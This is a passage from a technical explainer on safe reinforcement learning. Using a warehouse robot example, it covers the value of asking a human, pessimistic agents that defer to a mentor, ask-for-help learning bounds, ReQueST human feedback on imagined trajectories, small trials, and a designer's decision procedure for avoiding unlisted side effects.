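If each model is equally likely to be right, the expected scores are

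push without asking: 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × (−1.0) = 3.4

ask, then choose: 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 4.0

A conclusive answer can therefore raise the expected score by up to 0.6 points for a robot that would have pushed the crate. A more cautious robot would have carried the crate for a score of 2.0, so the answer can raise its expected score by up to 2.0 points. If asking a question lowers the score by 1 point, only the cautious robot should ask. The bolder robot has more to learn about the danger, but it expects the answer to change its choice only one time in five.

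Real answers are sometimes wrong. If the person is right 90% of the time, both when the rack would fall and when it wouldn't, the expected score after asking is 3.74, and the answer's value to the bolder robot drops from 0.6 to 0.34. Below about 77% accuracy, the answer is worth nothing to that robot, because its best choice is to push regardless of what the person says.

Calculating the value of asking does not help with the strap. All five models lead to the same wrong score of 3.8 for cutting it, so no answer the robot considers possible would change its choice, and the result is zero. The true score is −4, so a warning that led the robot to carry the crate instead would be worth 6.0.

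Asking about the wrong action can even lead to harm. If the robot can also cut the strap, asking about the push has a calculated value of 0.56. If it asks and the person correctly answers that the rack would fall, the robot cuts the strap, because that has the next-highest score.

A designer can still find an upper limit on the value of asking without using the models' forecasts for the strap. If cutting the strap did no harm, the score would be 4, which is 2.0 more than the score for carrying the crate, so permission to cut it can't be worth more than 2.0. If asking would lower the score by more than that, the robot should carry the crate without asking. Otherwise a person should decide, because the models can't show whether the question is necessary.

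### The pessimistic agent and its mentor

The calculation failed because none of the five models included the harm. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, the 2020 paper by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, deals with this by considering a vastly larger set of models. Its agent starts with some belief in every world model up to a chosen level of computational complexity, and in many models of how its mentor behaves. The mentor can be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

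1. It updates the weight of every model using what it has observed.
2. It takes the most probable world models, one by one, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction q.
3. It finds the policy with the highest expected return under the worst of those models.
4. It picks one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
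5. If the mentor's result beats the worst-case result by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case result is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

In the rack example, any q of at least 0.8 keeps all five models, so the robot carries the crate, with a worst-case score of 1.9. It might still defer if it sampled a mentor who pushes racks and a world where pushing is harmless, because pushing would score 4.5 there, well above 1.9.

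The main theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a robot cutting a strap. Imagine a twin of the real world that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. If w is the weight the agent initially gave this twin, then

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − q)/w

Until E happens, the twin fits the observations exactly as well as the real world does, so evidence can't lower its weight relative to the real world's. The real world's own weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value. If q is close enough to 1, the twin therefore probably stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case return of zero. The agent chooses another plan if one has a positive worst-case return, and otherwise defers.

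If "cut" were a separate action, this would protect the strap even though nobody had told the agent why straps matter. It wouldn't protect the strap if the robot couldn't tell snapping it from an ordinary trip. The theorem also allows the mentor to cause E, and it doesn't protect against causing E again.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The agent's models must include the real world and the mentor's actual policy. The agent's actual rewards must stay above some positive minimum. The event must also be simple enough for a program to recognize from the agent's history within the chosen limits on time and memory.

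The required level of pessimism can be extreme. If the twin starts with a weight of one in a million, a 95% guarantee needs q = 0.99999995. The agent must then plan for the worst of all the models except those that share the last 20-millionth of the total weight. Cohen and Hutter say the calculation is practical only for very simple sets of models. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the chance of deferring approaches zero, but they give no limit on how long this takes. The theorem is valuable as proof that an agent can avoid harms nobody has listed, but a warehouse could not run it as a method. Bengio and colleagues later used the same worst-case idea to bound the probability of harm.

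### How often an agent has to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, an agent must either ask its mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can ask less and less often if the mentor's policy is of a kind that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that must also earn a high reward. In its starting problem, "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which. Trial and error cannot guarantee a good result, but a mentor can point out the right action. The paper's agent asks for help in unfamiliar states and reuses the answers in similar ones.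 The number of questions and the total reward lost compared with the mentor both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The limit on lost reward grows with the number of steps T roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions in which states can differ. To cut the limit on the average loss per step to a tenth, the agent needs 10,000 times as many steps if n is 1, and 10²² times as many if n is 10.

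This method also depends on a measure of similarity between states, so the robot would never ask about a strap that the state leaves out. To prompt a question in that case, the robot needs a sensor for straps or a rule written in advance, such as asking before it cuts anything.

### Showing a person the imagined outcome

People may find it easier to judge a predicted result than a description of a plan. Slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019) raise the question of whether agents need to measure side effects at all, or can instead learn to avoid them with people's help. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that collects such help before the agent acts.

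ReQueST first trains a model on recorded behavior, so that it can generate imagined sequences of states and actions. A person labels each step of these sequences good, neutral or unsafe, and several networks learn to predict the labels. The method chooses each sequence τ to maximize

J(τ) + c · log p(τ)

where J estimates how informative the labels would be, p is the model's probability for the sequence, and c controls how realistic the sequence must be. ReQueST looks for sequences that the networks disagree about, rate highly, rate poorly or have seen nothing like. The highly rated ones matter for side effects because they let a person catch a harmful plan that the agent would otherwise have chosen. The cycle continues until the person is satisfied, and the agent then plans with the two learned models.

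Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In a navigation task, the agent trained at one corner of a square, then started its test at the opposite corner, near a trap. ReQueST learned to recognize all the unsafe states without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that collected labels only from real attempts learned to recognize none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. When the test began in the training corner, ReQueST did about as well as those methods or worse.

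The navigation result is good evidence for asking about imagined situations, but it doesn't test a learned forecast, because Reddy and colleagues supplied the rules of movement and let the method place the agent anywhere in the square. ReQueST still beat the other methods in a car-racing game, where it used a model learned from random driving. Random driving can be unsafe, though, and Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead.

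### ReQueST in 3D environments

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off, using only images from its own viewpoint. Twenty contractors explored the platform for a total of 160 hours, and the model was trained on the recordings. Labeling 700 clips generated by the model took another 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment.

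The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but it fell off more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them due to contractors' mistakes. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings with falls and repeated the process, the new agent was about as safe as the first.

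This is the most encouraging result here for forecasting untried harm, but the agent didn't have to predict a fall, because the contractors gave the lowest score to being close to the edge and the safe recordings included plenty of approaches to it. The method works less well when there is no visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the situation becomes unsafe almost as soon as the grip opens, and cutting the strap is similar.

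The imagined clips also had serious faults. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long scenes sometimes broke down into a jumble of colors. Contractors were told to draw a zero when a clip was too blurry to understand, the same score as for a view with no apples. A system for forecasting side effects should record such a clip as "unknown", because scoring it zero would make an unclear forecast look harmless.

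Rahtz and colleagues say their model was not accurate or stable enough to check the finished agent's safety. They chose some settings by running agents in the actual test environment, which they note isn't an option in the real world. Better video models should make the clips clearer, but if the model wrongly shows the rack standing after a push, a person who sees only the clip may approve the push. The person should also see the current scene and a list of what the data don't cover.

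### Small trials and new data

A small trial can answer a question when nobody knows the answer, but it may miss an effect that appears only at full scale. Suppose the friction coefficient between the rack and the floor is 0.7. By the tipping rule given earlier, a push 50 cm above the floor tips a 60 cm deep rack once the force exceeds 60% of the rack's weight. With less force, the rack doesn't move. A trial at half the tipping force would seem to confirm the model's forecast that racks stay still.

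A better trial measures the quantity that the forecast depends on. A push only 20 cm above the floor would need a force of 150% of the rack's weight to tip it, so this rack would slide first. The force at which it starts to slide gives the friction coefficient, and an engineer can then calculate that the higher push would tip it. If the load is centered and secure, the robot can slide the rack back afterward. No small trial with the strap would be as informative, because a stack may stand firmly until the strap is almost loose, and it may fall long after the trial ends.

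The most expensive option is to collect data elsewhere. For example, warehouse staff could push racks with dummy loads in an empty yard. Rahtz and colleagues suggest training a model on dropped plastic cups and hoping that what it learns carries over to porcelain ones. The new data must include the unusual behavior, because, as Rahtz and colleagues note, ordinary helicopter flights would not teach a model about aerobatics.

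More data may not be enough. In a separate test, Rahtz and colleagues found that the benefit of extra recordings leveled off at around 100,000, and the model still had some of the same visual faults. They suspect the model's design was the main limitation. A retrained model therefore has to pass the withheld-action test again before the robot relies on it.

### A decision procedure

Before the robot starts work, the designer should list the serious harms, set a limit on the probability of each, and test a safe way to stop. Certain actions, such as cutting anything, should always require permission. The robot and its operators can then follow these steps:

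1. **Sort the actions.** Use the earlier procedure to classify each action as covered, reachable or unsupported for each serious harm. Set aside any action that is unsupported for even one of them, however low its forecast impact.
2. **Score the rest.** Subtract the impact penalty, including the allowance for uncertainty. Discard actions that exceed a limit on harm, and keep the best remaining action as the fallback. If none remains, the fallback is the tested way to stop.
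3. **Decide whether to look further.** For each action set aside, calculate its score if it did no harm at all. If this exceeds the fallback's score by less than the cost of a question, take the fallback.
4. **Ask.** Show a person the present scene, the proposed action, the forecast and the gaps in the data. Treat "I don't know" and silence as refusals. If the person can explain why the action is safe, check that the explanation fits the present case before going ahead.
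5. **Consider a trial.** Run one only if people can undo its worst plausible result, it measures something that determines the full-scale effect, and someone will watch long enough to see delayed harm.
6. **Collect data elsewhere.** If no suitable trial exists and the action would be useful often enough to justify the expense, gather examples where a failure can't hurt anyone. Retrain the model, repeat the withheld-action test and return to step 1.
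7. **Keep the fallback in the meantime.** Waiting for an answer or for new data is never a reason to try the action. If the fallback itself becomes unsafe, hand control to a person or use the tested way to stop.
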